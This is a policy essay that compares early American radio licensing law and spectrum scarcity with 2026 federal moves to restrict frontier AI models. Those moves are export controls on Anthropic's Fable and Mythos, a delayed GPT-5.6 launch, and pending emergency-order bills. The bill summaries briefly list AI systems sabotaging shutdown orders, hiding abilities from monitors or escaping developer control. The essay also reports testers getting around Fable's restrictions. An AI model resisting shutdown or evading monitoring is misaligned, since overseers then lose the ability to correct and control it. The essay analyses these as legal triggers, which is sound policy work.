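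The main evidence for that last point is *Tribune v. Oak Leaves*, an Illinois state court case. The *Chicago Tribune*'s station had been broadcasting on 302.8 metres since December 1925. In September 1926, according to StudyBuddy Pro, a competitor moved to the same wavelength or within 50 kHz of it. CaseBriefsCo's *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station, Inc* reports the *Tribune*'s argument that it had used the wavelength first, had spent money on the station and had an audience that knew where to find it. In November the judge sided with the *Tribune* and ordered the competitor to stay at least 50 kHz away. He treated the wavelength much as the law treated unclaimed land, which a settler could acquire by using it.

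Three weeks later Congress required applicants to waive this kind of claim. Senator Clarence Dill, who wrote much of the 1927 Act, later said its purpose from the beginning was "to prevent private ownership of wave lengths" (quoted in Reason, 2024). Hazlett argues that established broadcasters accepted regulation in return for protection from new competitors, and that politicians gained influence over a powerful new medium without owning the stations.

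The broadcasters' 1925 resolution supports the first half of this bargain. Hoover's memoirs give some support to the idea that he needed a crisis. In a passage quoted by the Hoover Institution, he wrote that "the very success of the voluntary system" had made legislation harder to get.

It is much less clear that Hoover created the crisis deliberately. He had been asking for the same powers since 1922, when the industry was growing well under his supervision. Hazlett emphasizes that Hoover consulted the Attorney General instead of appealing the Zenith ruling, but Zenith was a criminal case, and the government generally cannot appeal an acquittal. Hoover could have brought another case elsewhere, though he might have lost that one too.

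*Oak Leaves* was also a weak basis for a national system. A state trial judge issued the ruling early in the case, and it could not directly protect a station in Ohio from one in Iowa. A 50 kHz gap between stations leaves room for at most twenty to broadcast at once in any city, and New York and Chicago together had more than a hundred. Courts enforcing first-come rights would have had to silence many of these or make them share time, as the commission did, but they would have chosen by date rather than by public service.

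In *Radio Regulation Revisited* (2003), the historians David Moss and Michael Fein accept that legislators knew about property rights but dispute the motive, arguing that Congress feared political monopoly. Legislators believed that frequencies were few and that whoever controlled them could shape public opinion, so they were afraid to sell them or give them away permanently. Hoover told Congress in 1924 that it was "inconceivable" that Americans would let any one group control broadcasting. Moss and Fein also ask why politicians who simply wanted power over business did not regulate every industry this way. Newspapers had political influence too, but nobody thought their number was limited.

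This is the more convincing explanation of why Congress refused to allow private ownership, and Moss and Fein do not deny that self-interest played some part. Hazlett better explains why the largest broadcasters were so willing to be regulated. In a sequel on the Communications Act of 1934, Hazlett (2014) points out that Congress re-enacted the 1927 Act in full after seven years, which suggests that it liked the results. This is good evidence that the 1927 Act was not simply a mistake, but legislators who feared monopoly would also have kept the law.

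Kirkpatrick criticises the standard account for overlooking that by 1927 several cities, including Chicago, Seattle and St. Louis, were trying to regulate radio themselves. He sees the 1927 federal law partly as a way to take control back from them. New York, California and Illinois are now in a similar position with AI, though they regulate companies that can train a model in one state and sell it in all the others.

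### Fixed thresholds and the power to change them

Congress could not have foreseen broadcasting in 1912, but it could have let an official adjust the rules. Legislators writing AI laws already know that a compute threshold will become outdated as training methods improve. If the statute fixes the threshold at 10^26 operations and the office in charge can only recommend a new number, as in California, developers may build dangerous models below the threshold while the office waits for the legislature, much as Hoover waited from 1922 to 1927. The office should be able to change the threshold itself, after giving notice and publishing its reasons. But the law also has to state the threshold's purpose, such as covering models that could cause the catastrophic harms the state laws define. Otherwise a developer could ask a court what rule the legislature gave the office to follow, as Judge Wilkerson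 asked about the limits on Zenith's hours.

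## Power to refuse and power to shut down, in radio law and in AI policy

Under the Radio Act of 1912, the Secretary of Commerce could not refuse a licence to a qualified applicant, but the President could shut down every private station in the country. American AI policy had a similar imbalance by the summer of 2026. No federal statute required frontier developers to get permission before releasing a model, but a letter from the Secretary of Commerce led Anthropic, a leading developer, to withdraw its two newest models from all customers.

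### The President's power to close stations

The U.S. Congress required every station licence to provide that, "in time of war or public peril or disaster", the President could close the station and have its apparatus removed, or let a government department use the station "upon just compensation to the owners". The Act did not define public peril, and the President did not have to give reasons, hold a hearing or say when a station could reopen. The promise of compensation follows the words about government use, so an owner whose station the President only closed may have had no claim.

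Woodrow Wilson used the power on 6 April 1917, the day the United States entered the First World War. He ordered the Navy to take over the stations it needed and allowed it to close the others. Amateurs had to stop transmitting and dismantle their sets. The government also banned private receivers, which is harder to justify from the text of the Act, because the power to close a station was a term of its licence and nobody needed a licence to listen.

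The fighting stopped in November 1918, but amateurs stayed off the air. Josephus Daniels, the Secretary of the Navy, wanted the Navy to control radio permanently. Congressman Alexander, who had introduced the House's radio bill in 1911, introduced a bill to do this. Amateurs and radio companies opposed it, and the House committee shelved it in early 1919. The government allowed private receivers again that April and amateur transmitters from 1 October, nearly eleven months after the armistice.

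Closing amateur stations during the war made sense because an amateur could interfere with naval messages or reveal a ship's position. Keeping them closed for months after the armistice is much harder to defend, and the Act did not require anyone to justify doing so.

Congress kept a version of this power, which is now section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey of the laws that officials might use to oversee advanced AI, ranked section 606(c) among the less promising options. The survey ranked export controls near the top and predicted that officials would soon find new uses for them.

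### The June order and the export controls

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order opens with a refusal to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation" and sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers would show the government their most capable models before releasing them. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compares the signed order with a May draft, which gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, and the final order allowed up to 30.

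The order also stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, in a passage quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

Ten days later the Department of Commerce barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable widely that week as a limited version of Mythos, which it had restricted to a small group because of its hacking abilities. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company responded by disabling both models for everyone. A ban on foreign nationals can easily have this effect because, as LawAI explains, showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, and an online service seldom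 knows its customers' nationality.

AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the export controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models. The government did not publish the directive. Anthropic said the directive cited "national security authorities", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). Reuters later obtained Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to the company. According to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026), the main concern in the letter was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

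The administration blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies testing Fable found a way around its restrictions that gave access to the stronger model's full hacking abilities. If that is true, the government had a serious reason to act quickly. Anthropic disagreed with the directive but not with the idea that a government might stop a release. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it asked for a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

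Lutnick rescinded the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic said it would restore access the next day.

Export law is a poor substitute for a power designed for AI because, as LawAI points out, it generally does not cover software that its maker has published without restrictions. The Department could act against Fable, which Anthropic ran on computers it controlled and could switch off in an evening, but the Department would have had much more difficulty with a model whose weights anyone could download.

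### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, two weeks after the export controls, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned to open the model to everyone that day, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as possible. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress quotes all three statements.

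In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for, but declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask what it contained. A developer deciding whether to take part may know the terms, but its customers and the public do not.

### Whether companies now need a licence in practice

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank that often criticises the Trump administration, argues that these steps together amount to de facto licensing, though no single one does. By its account, the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who can use it early and when it can be released to the public. Congress has authorised none of this. OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market, so its agreement to a request is weak evidence that it felt free to refuse.

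The think tank also fears that officials could abuse the arrangement. They might give one political party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other, or hold back one company's model while approving that of a rival in which the President's family had invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but the framework is secret, so outsiders could not easily find out. The article concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects mainly to the lack of rules, disclosure and access to a court.

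In the administration's simpler account, its order created no licence, and the Commerce Department responded to one company's specific failure and lifted the controls once the company had dealt with it. On this view, the Fable case was more like a product recall than a refused licence.

The GPT-5.6 release is better evidence for de facto licensing than the controls on Anthropic, which were a binding order rather than an informal approval. OpenAI wanted an open launch but held back because officials asked it to, and it launched broadly only after they agreed, though no statute required it to wait. One twelve-day delay does not yet amount to a licensing system, but the August framework could create one. The controls on Anthropic still gave companies a reason to take later requests seriously.

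Hoover's control of broadcasting also went beyond his clear legal authority, but unlike the Commerce Department of 2026, he had no effective penalty to impose when Zenith stopped complying. One company's defiance is therefore less likely to bring down the AI arrangement. The arrangement is also less likely to reach a judge, because a developer that sued would put its next release at risk.

### What the bills in Congress would allow

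Members of Congress have proposed several ways to put the power to stop a model into law. The table compares the main proposals with the President's power under the 1912 Act.

| Law or proposal | Who decides | What they can stop | Standard | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio Act of 1912 | President | Any licensed station | War, public peril or disaster | None in the Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Development, release or internal use of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Present or impending catastrophic risk | Hearing at the Department; federal district court in Washington once an order is final |
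| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Operation of, or access to, a system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop | A listed incident has already happened | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours; D.C. Circuit within 60 days |
| Senate draft | Not settled | Release of certain models among the most capable | Government judges the model unsafe | Federal court |

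The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among the bill's five original cosponsors.

The bill does not require a developer to get a licence before training or releasing a model. Large developers would have to register, as they must in New York and Illinois, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that the bill aims to override the frontier safety laws of those states and California. The bill's only licences are for auditors, which it calls "independent verification organizations". A new Under Secretary of Commerce would issue these licences, and could refuse an auditor that was too close to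 the AI industry or had an inadequate plan for testing. Each of the very largest developers would have to hire a licensed auditor. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then issue an emergency order.

This test is far more precise than "public peril". The Secretary would have to find a foreseeable and material risk, present or impending, of harm on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic. The danger would also have to be of a listed kind: a model helping somebody build a biological or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

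Orders would come in two stages. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but without notice if the danger was too urgent. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have thirty days to hold it and decide. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, so if both sides used all their time, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time. If Congress had put such a rule in the 1912 Act, Wilson would have had to justify the order several times to keep the amateurs silent after the armistice.

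The weakest part of the bill is its treatment of the courts. No judge could review the merits of a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. Until then, a developer could challenge the law's constitutionality but not the evidence against its model. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, no court would ever examine that evidence. Forty-five days is almost four times as long as OpenAI waited with GPT-5.6, and long enough for a company to lose many of its customers to a competitor. A judge could review the evidence in private within a week or two while the order stayed in force.

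The bill also tries to prevent a repeat of June. It would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. But the clause depends on the government's stated grounds. Lutnick's letter mentioned foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could say that a restriction was an ordinary export matter. A developer could argue that the real ground was the model's danger, since the clause applies even when catastrophic risk is only a substantial part of the reason. A quiet request to delay a launch could count too, but only if a company was willing to go to court.

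Another problem is that the Under Secretary could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. The bill tells the Under Secretary to consider improvements in algorithmic efficiency, which would normally be a reason to lower the threshold. To lower it, the office would have to go back to Congress, as Hoover did.

Unlike the 1912 Act, the FRONTIER Act provides no compensation. This is reasonable when an order is justified. The amateurs of 1917 had done nothing wrong, and the government closed their stations for the country's benefit, whereas the Secretary could stop a model only because the model itself was dangerous. The case for paying a developer is stronger when the Secretary turns out to have been mistaken.

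The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Congressman Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917, would require companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from a covered system to be able to shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, working through the government's cybersecurity agency, could order a shutdown only after one of the incidents listed in the bill. These include an AI system sabotaging an order to shut down, hiding its abilities from a monitor, or causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage by behaving in a way its developer did not intend.

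This power would not have covered the Fable case as the administration described it, because companies found the problem in testing and the bill excludes structured tests. The trigger is otherwise too broad. "Loss of control" covers any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, and a minor fault in an office assistant might qualify. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, which helps, but the bill sets no expiry date for orders, and a company's petition fails if the Secretary does not answer it within five days. Disobeying an order could bring a penalty of up to $20 million a day, twice the civil penalty in the FRONTIER Act.

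The closest proposal to a true power of refusal is a bill under discussion in the Senate. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were drafting a bill to let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. The bill would also require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. As of 14 September, the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the tests, and the bill's value depends on both.

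Congress has moved slowly on AI legislation. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing in August for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September. He also wanted to add rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found on 17 September that none of the eleven AI bills that committees had approved had reached the House floor.

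### Clear authority from Congress

If Congress created a discretionary licence, developers would probably challenge it in court. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that a licensing law could survive such a challenge, but that an agency could not build a full licensing system from its existing powers. Both want the government to be able to restrict dangerous models, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI.

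The main obstacle is the "major questions" doctrine. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not make power companies shift from coal to other sources, because Congress had not clearly authorised a change of such economic importance. Two years later the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024, so Mark and Scher have no doubt that a licensing system would raise a major question.

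President Biden's 2023 order on reporting large models relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. Mark and Scher argue that Congress meant that law to secure supplies for national defence, not to keep products off the market. LawAI reads that law more broadly and calls some of the public arguments against Biden's order "legally dubious", but it also concludes that existing laws could not support a complete licensing system. Under both analyses, Congress would have to pass a new law to create one.

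In the Zenith case, Judge Wilkerson asked whether Congress had given Hoover authority over hours and what standard he was to follow. A modern AI statute must answer both questions. It could clearly authorize an official to refuse any model yet give no guidance about which models to refuse. The Supreme Court said in 1928 that Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" when it delegates power, and the courts have not required much detail. A test as loose as the "public interest" standard of 1927 might therefore be enough in law. It would be a bad choice for AI, because an official could use it to reject a model for its politics as easily as for its danger.

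The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk would probably have satisfied Wilkerson. The August framework might contain an equally good standard, but a developer cannot use a secret standard to show a judge that officials have ignored it.

Even clear authority can be slow to use. According to Mark and Scher, the White House may take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule, the public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review may take another 90 days. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time needed to write the rule or answer the comments, while the FRONTIER Act would require its main rules within 180 days. Congress can shorten the process by exempting an agency from review. A tight deadline may imply an exemption, but stating it in the statute would be safer.

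### Free speech

A law that controls the release of a language model may also restrict speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the training methods that engineers write and discuss, but probably not a model's weights, which are instructions for a machine and unreadable to humans. They expect courts to protect much of the text that people use a model to produce, as the user's speech rather than the model's. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these points.

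If a court did find protected speech, it would treat a licence as a prior restraint, a restriction that applies before anyone has spoken. Such a licence can be lawful if the standards are clear, the decision is prompt, the applicant has access to a court, and the government must justify a refusal. Several of these safeguards come from a 1965 case about a film censor in Maryland.

The GPT-5.6 episode falls well short of these safeguards. The decision was fairly prompt, but the public has seen no standard, and a company that agrees to a request has no refusal to appeal. The FRONTIER Act does much better because it defines the risk, sets deadlines, and makes the Secretary prove the case at the hearing. In court, however, the burden would shift to the developer, who would have to show that a final order was arbitrary or unlawful. The bar on reviewing provisional orders would also be open to challenge.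 The Kill Switch Act lets the Secretary reject a petition by doing nothing, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to justify the decision.

A court might dispense with these safeguards if the rules did not concern a model's output. A limit on where a developer stores its weights would probably meet that condition. A test of whether a model will produce instructions for making a biological weapon is a harder case, because the examiner has to read the answers. The government would then have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think it could, citing a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban even training terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution. They expect judges to be more sceptical about the risk of a model escaping human control, which may seem too speculative.

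The government would face a much harder test if it tried to stop researchers from publishing their findings, because it would have to prove that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A federal judge accepted such an argument in 1979 and stopped a magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

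### Due process

Mark and Scher consider due process a minor problem for a licensing law, provided the law specifies what a developer is entitled to and from when. They discuss it under the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds the states. The Fifth Amendment would apply to a federal licence, but the practical question is similar. An agency generally owes more procedure to someone who already holds a right than to someone requesting a benefit it may refuse.

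Intercity Radio had a right to its licence under the 1912 Act. In 1927 Congress ended that right and made applicants waive claims based on earlier use of a wavelength. An AI statute would need a similar provision, because a developer may spend billions of dollars training a model before asking to release it, and will then argue that the government cannot make that investment worthless. Congress could prevent this argument by stating that permission to train a model gives no right to release it, and by requiring the agency to publish its release tests before training begins.

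## How far the radio spectrum is a finite resource

Radio frequencies are fixed, but the number of stations that can share them depends on the equipment, the distance between stations and how much interference people will tolerate. Even when no more stations can fit, officials do not necessarily have to choose who gets to use the frequencies. People who doubt that radio licensing is a useful precedent for AI usually object that the spectrum is finite, whereas companies can always build more computers, but this is only partly true of radio.

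### The wavelength plan of 1912

Congress divided up the wavelengths in the Act itself, mainly by closing one long stretch to everyone except the government.

| Wavelength (metres) | Frequency (kHz) | Position of private and commercial stations |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,600 | Below 187.5 | Open to commercial stations |
| Over 600, up to 1,600 | 187.5 to 500 | Closed |
| 600 | 500 | Ships and public coast stations had to be able to use it |
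| 300 | 1,000 | Ships and public coast stations had to be able to use it |
| Others between 600 and 200 | 500 to 1,500 | Open to commercial stations |
| 200 and below | 1,500 and above | Open to amateurs and commercial stations |

Measuring in metres makes the government's share look larger than it was. Its reserved band was 1,000 metres wide and the band from 600 down to 200 metres was only 400, but the reserved band covered about 312 kHz and the other covered 1,000 kHz. The government had roughly a fifth of all the frequencies up to 1,500 kHz to itself. The Secretary could change the limits of the reserved band only to match an international agreement.

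Dividing the wavelengths would have achieved little if each transmitter had transmitted across several of them. Many spark sets contained two linked circuits that interacted and sent out two waves at once. The U.S. Congress therefore required a "pure wave", in which no secondary wave had more than a tenth of the energy of the strongest. It also required a "sharp wave", with the decrement of two-tenths described earlier. A ship in distress could ignore the rule on sharpness and tune its transmitter for "a maximum of interference", because a broad signal would reach operators listening on other wavelengths.

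Other rules limited the area that each message covered. Ships had to use the least power necessary and generally had to send to the nearest shore station. They could use no more than one kilowatt within fifteen nautical miles of a naval station, and no more than half a kilowatt within five.

Where the Act's other rules were not enough to protect a naval station from interference, some nearby private stations had to stay silent for the first fifteen minutes of each hour. The naval station, in turn, could transmit only during those fifteen minutes, except to help a ship in distress. This restriction was unusual because the Act mostly left government stations alone.

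### How many signals would fit

The decrement limit makes it possible to estimate how many spark signals could work side by side between 600 and 200 metres. Engineers describe the sharpness of an oscillation by its quality factor, Q, which is 2π times the energy stored divided by the energy lost in one swing. Energy varies with the square of a swing's height, so a decrement of 0.2 in height means that energy drains away at a rate of about 0.4 per swing. This gives

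Q = 2π/0.4 = π/0.2 ≈ 15.7

A signal's width, measured between the points where its power is half the peak, is its frequency divided by Q. The width of a spark signal at the legal limit was therefore about one-sixteenth of its frequency, or 32 kHz at 600 metres, 64 kHz at 300 metres and 95 kHz at 200 metres.

Because the signals widen as the frequency rises, dividing the whole 1,000 kHz by a single width would give the wrong answer. Each signal ends at a frequency about 6.6 per cent higher than where it begins, and the top of the range is three times the bottom. The number that fit is

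number = Q × ln 3 ≈ 15.7 × 1.1 ≈ 17

where ln is the natural logarithm. At the 10 kHz spacing of present-day American AM broadcasting, the same range holds 100 channels.

The count of 17 is rough and probably too high. About half of a spark signal's energy fell outside the width used here, so a powerful station could drown out a ship's faint signal several channels away. Some transmitters were more sharply tuned than the law required, which would raise the number. Telegraph stations also took turns, so many of them could share a wavelength.

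Morse code needs very little bandwidth, and the shortage of spectrum in 1912 came almost entirely from spark transmitters. A transmitter that produces a steady wave can send twenty words a minute in a band about 100 hertz wide, so 10,000 such signals would fit between the wavelengths of 600 and 200 metres if there were no gaps between them.

### What can grow and what cannot

No invention will add frequencies between 500 and 1,500 kHz, but engineers have made many higher ones usable. The amateurs' short-wave discovery was an early step. An international treaty now allocates frequencies from 8.3 kHz to 275 GHz, according to *The Perfect Way to Manage Spectrum* (Webb, Medeisis and Minervini, 2025). That range is more than 180,000 times as wide as everything below 1,500 kHz.

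However, the new frequencies cannot replace the old ones for every purpose. In *The AI Boom Still Runs on Old-Fashioned Airwaves*, Westling and Stout (2026) explain that low frequencies travel a long way and pass through buildings but carry relatively little data. The highest ones in use carry enormous amounts, but mainly suit crowded places such as stadiums and campuses. A telephone company can therefore run short of frequencies that work inside rural homes while plenty of others are unused.

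Stations can also use the same frequency if they are far enough apart. The American Historical Association's *How Far Should the Government Control Radio?* (1946) reports that all but about 150 of the 732 stations of 1927 stayed on the air using only 90 channels, or between six and seven stations per channel. The Federal Radio Commission spaced them out, limited their power and staggered their hours. The commission itself was less optimistic, warning that at least 400 stations would have to close. Both accounts can be right if many of the surviving stations broadcast for only part of the day or put up with some interference.

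Mobile telephone networks take reuse much further. Each mast covers a small area at low power, so another mast a short distance away can use the same frequency for a different call. A company can therefore add capacity by building more masts instead of using more spectrum. If it halves the distance between masts that share a frequency, it can fit four times as many of them into a city.

Better receivers help too, but the people who have to buy them may not be the ones who benefit. Webb and colleagues describe how companies fit cheap receivers while the neighbouring frequencies are quiet, then complain when somebody starts using those frequencies. Aircraft altimeters are a current example. They work at 4.2 to 4.4 GHz, and the FCC plans to sell frequencies up to 4.14 GHz for mobile networks. Brome (2026) reports in *FCC Announces Upper C-Band Spectrum Auction* that the new signals could interfere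 with older altimeters, and that the auction will help to pay for replacing them.

Some of the shortage comes from caution. Regulators leave unused frequencies and land around each licensed system, usually enough to prevent interference in the worst case. Westling and Stout complain that these calculations can assume every transmitter is running at full power in the worst possible place at the same moment. When the FCC opened the 6 GHz band, it instead estimated how likely interference was, and the D.C. Circuit upheld this approach. Worst-case planning does little harm in an empty band and still makes sense for an altimeter, but in a crowded band it can exclude users who would cause no harmful interference.

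### Shannon's formula

Narrower signals and better receivers cannot improve a channel for ever. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out the greatest rate at which a channel can carry information while keeping errors as rare as the sender likes:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the channel width in hertz, S is the signal power at the receiver, and N is the noise power there.

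A channel 10 kHz wide, with a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise, can carry at most about 100,000 bits per second. Doubling the transmitter's power raises this limit to only about 110,000. Spreading the original power over twice the width raises it to about 179,000, slightly less than double because a wider channel also lets in more noise. Companies therefore value extra width much more than extra power. Extra power would also interfere with their neighbours' signals.

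The spark operators of 1912 transmitted far below this limit. Twenty words a minute is fewer than ten bits per second, and a spark station at 600 metres used 32 kHz of bandwidth to send it. At the signal-to-noise ratio in the example, a channel that wide could carry about 320,000 bits per second.

The formula also shows that interference is a matter of degree. Suppose a second station starts transmitting on the 10 kHz channel at a tenth of the first station's strength, and the receiver treats it as noise. The capacity drops from 100,000 to about 34,000 bits per second. A listener in 1926 would have heard two programmes at once, but a modern digital receiver could keep working at a lower rate.

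Shannon's limit applies to a single link between one transmitter and one receiver, with one aerial each. A whole city can send more, because many short links can use the same frequency and equipment with several aerials can send several streams at once. Any given set of equipment has a limit, but nobody can state a permanent number of stations that the spectrum can hold.

### Scarcity in the Supreme Court

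American judges built a constitutional doctrine on the limited number of stations the spectrum could carry. In *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld FCC rules that limited the national networks' contracts with local stations and the number of stations they could own. The networks wanted the commission only to direct traffic by keeping stations from interfering with one another. The Court replied that Congress had also given the commission "the burden of determining the composition of that traffic".

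The Court reasoned that there was a "fixed natural limitation" on how many stations could operate without interfering with one another, so some applicants would have to go without. Two applicants might be equally sound in their finances and engineering, and the Court doubted that the commission could choose between them on technical grounds alone. It concluded that the commission could consider which station would serve the public better, and that refusing a licence on that ground did not deny the applicant's right to free speech. But it warned that the case would be "wholly different" if the commission chose applicants for their political, economic or social views.

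The same opinion contains evidence against a fixed natural limit. The Court wrote that before the First World War there had been "more than enough frequencies for all the stations then in existence". If so, Congress started licensing in 1912 because stations interfered with one another even though there were enough frequencies to keep them apart. The spectrum filled up in the 1920s because many more people wanted to broadcast.

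In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court used the scarcity of frequencies to justify a rule about what stations broadcast. A Pennsylvania station had aired an attack on the writer Fred Cook, and the FCC ordered it to give Cook time to reply. The Court imagined 100 people applying for ten frequencies. All might have the same right to a licence, but only a few could get one. The government could therefore require those few to share their frequency with others, or to present views other than their own.

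The broadcasters argued that technology had ended the shortage of frequencies. The Court answered that demand had grown as fast as supply, and pointed to police radios, aircraft and five million transmitters on the citizens' band. In the ten largest television markets, stations had taken or applied for every commercial channel in the older VHF band and 44 of the 45 in the newer UHF band. But 84 of the 297 commercial UHF channels in the hundred largest markets were still free, which weakened the Court's argument from scarcity.

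The Court also made a better argument, which does not depend on how many frequencies remain. Even if a newcomer could find a channel, the established stations already had the audiences, experience and network contracts, partly because the government had chosen them years before. This argument is weaker where the present owner bought the station at its full market price, because the previous owner then received most of the value of the government's gift.

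### Coase on scarcity and prices

Ten years before *Red Lion*, the economist Ronald Coase attacked the idea that scarcity calls for a government commission. In *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959), he pointed out that almost everything people use is scarce, including land and labour, and that prices usually settle who gets it. Coase thought the disorder of the 1920s arose because broadcasters lacked clear rights that they could enforce and sell, not because radio was special. Farming would be chaotic too, he argued, if one person could plant a crop on a field, another could build a house on the crop, and a third could knock down the house to park cars.

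Coase also doubted that officials could compare the possible uses of a frequency. The Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023) quotes a passage that mentions the police, taxi companies, oil prospectors and film studios keeping in touch with their stars. No commissioner could know what a frequency was worth to each of these users, but each user could decide how much to bid. Leo Herzel, a law student, had made a similar proposal in 1951. When Coase presented the idea to the FCC in 1959, the first question was whether it was "all a big joke", according to Reason's *Ronald Coase vs. the Broadcast Monopolists*.

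Coase answers the Court's question about two equally qualified applicants by suggesting that the commission could give the licence to whichever one would pay more. Rules would still be needed to define what the owner of a frequency owns, because radio waves do not stop at a property line. Webb and colleagues list the conditions under which trading leads to efficient use: the rights must be precisely defined, people must be able to bargain at no cost, and the distribution of money must be ignored. Two telephone companies can come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but a broadcaster that spoils reception for 50,000 households cannot bargain with each of them.

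Prices also work badly for some valuable uses. A distress frequency earns nothing on most days, and a satellite or an aircraft needs the same frequencies in many countries. Webb and colleagues favour markets for most commercial bands but would keep government control where countries must coordinate or where the public needs a service that would be outbid.

### From lotteries to auctions

Congress took more than thirty years to accept part of Coase's proposal. In 1981 it let the FCC replace some comparisons between applicants with lotteries. A lottery is quick and takes no account of an applicant's opinions, but the winner may have no use for the licence except to sell it. Congress authorised auctions in 1993 but, as Hazlett notes in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, excluded radio and television licences. Hazlett attributes the delay partly to regulators' interest in keeping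 influence over broadcasters, which fits his account of the 1927 Act.

By 2009 bidding had become the usual way to award wireless licences. Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2009), in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, estimated, as a rule of thumb, that auctions had saved the United States about $17 billion in economic losses. They also point out that policy stopped well short of the property rights Coase wanted. The FCC still decides which frequencies to sell and what limits to put on them, and the winner receives only a licence.

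Spectrum auctions still raise large sums. Winslow (2026), in *FCC Raises $3.5 Billion in AWS-3 Wireless Auction*, reports that the FCC took more than $3.5 billion for 200 licences in June 2026. Law360's *FCC Spectrum Auction Pulls In More Than $3.5B* describes it as the first federal sale of wireless licences in years. The sale planned for 2027, just below the altimeters' band, covers 160 MHz, which is 160 times the width of the range from 600 to 200 metres.

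Satellite companies already use those 160 MHz. Brome reports that the winning bidders must help pay for the satellite companies to move, and that the mobile networks cannot begin before December 2030. An auction can settle who gets a frequency next, but somebody must first persuade or force the present user to leave. Westling and Stout add that federal agencies, above all the Department of Defense, hold much of the most useful spectrum. Congress has set a target of 800 MHz for new sales, but they argue that it cannot make an agency give up its frequencies. Law and politics cause this part of the shortage, as they did when Congress closed the waves between 600 and 1,600 metres to private stations.

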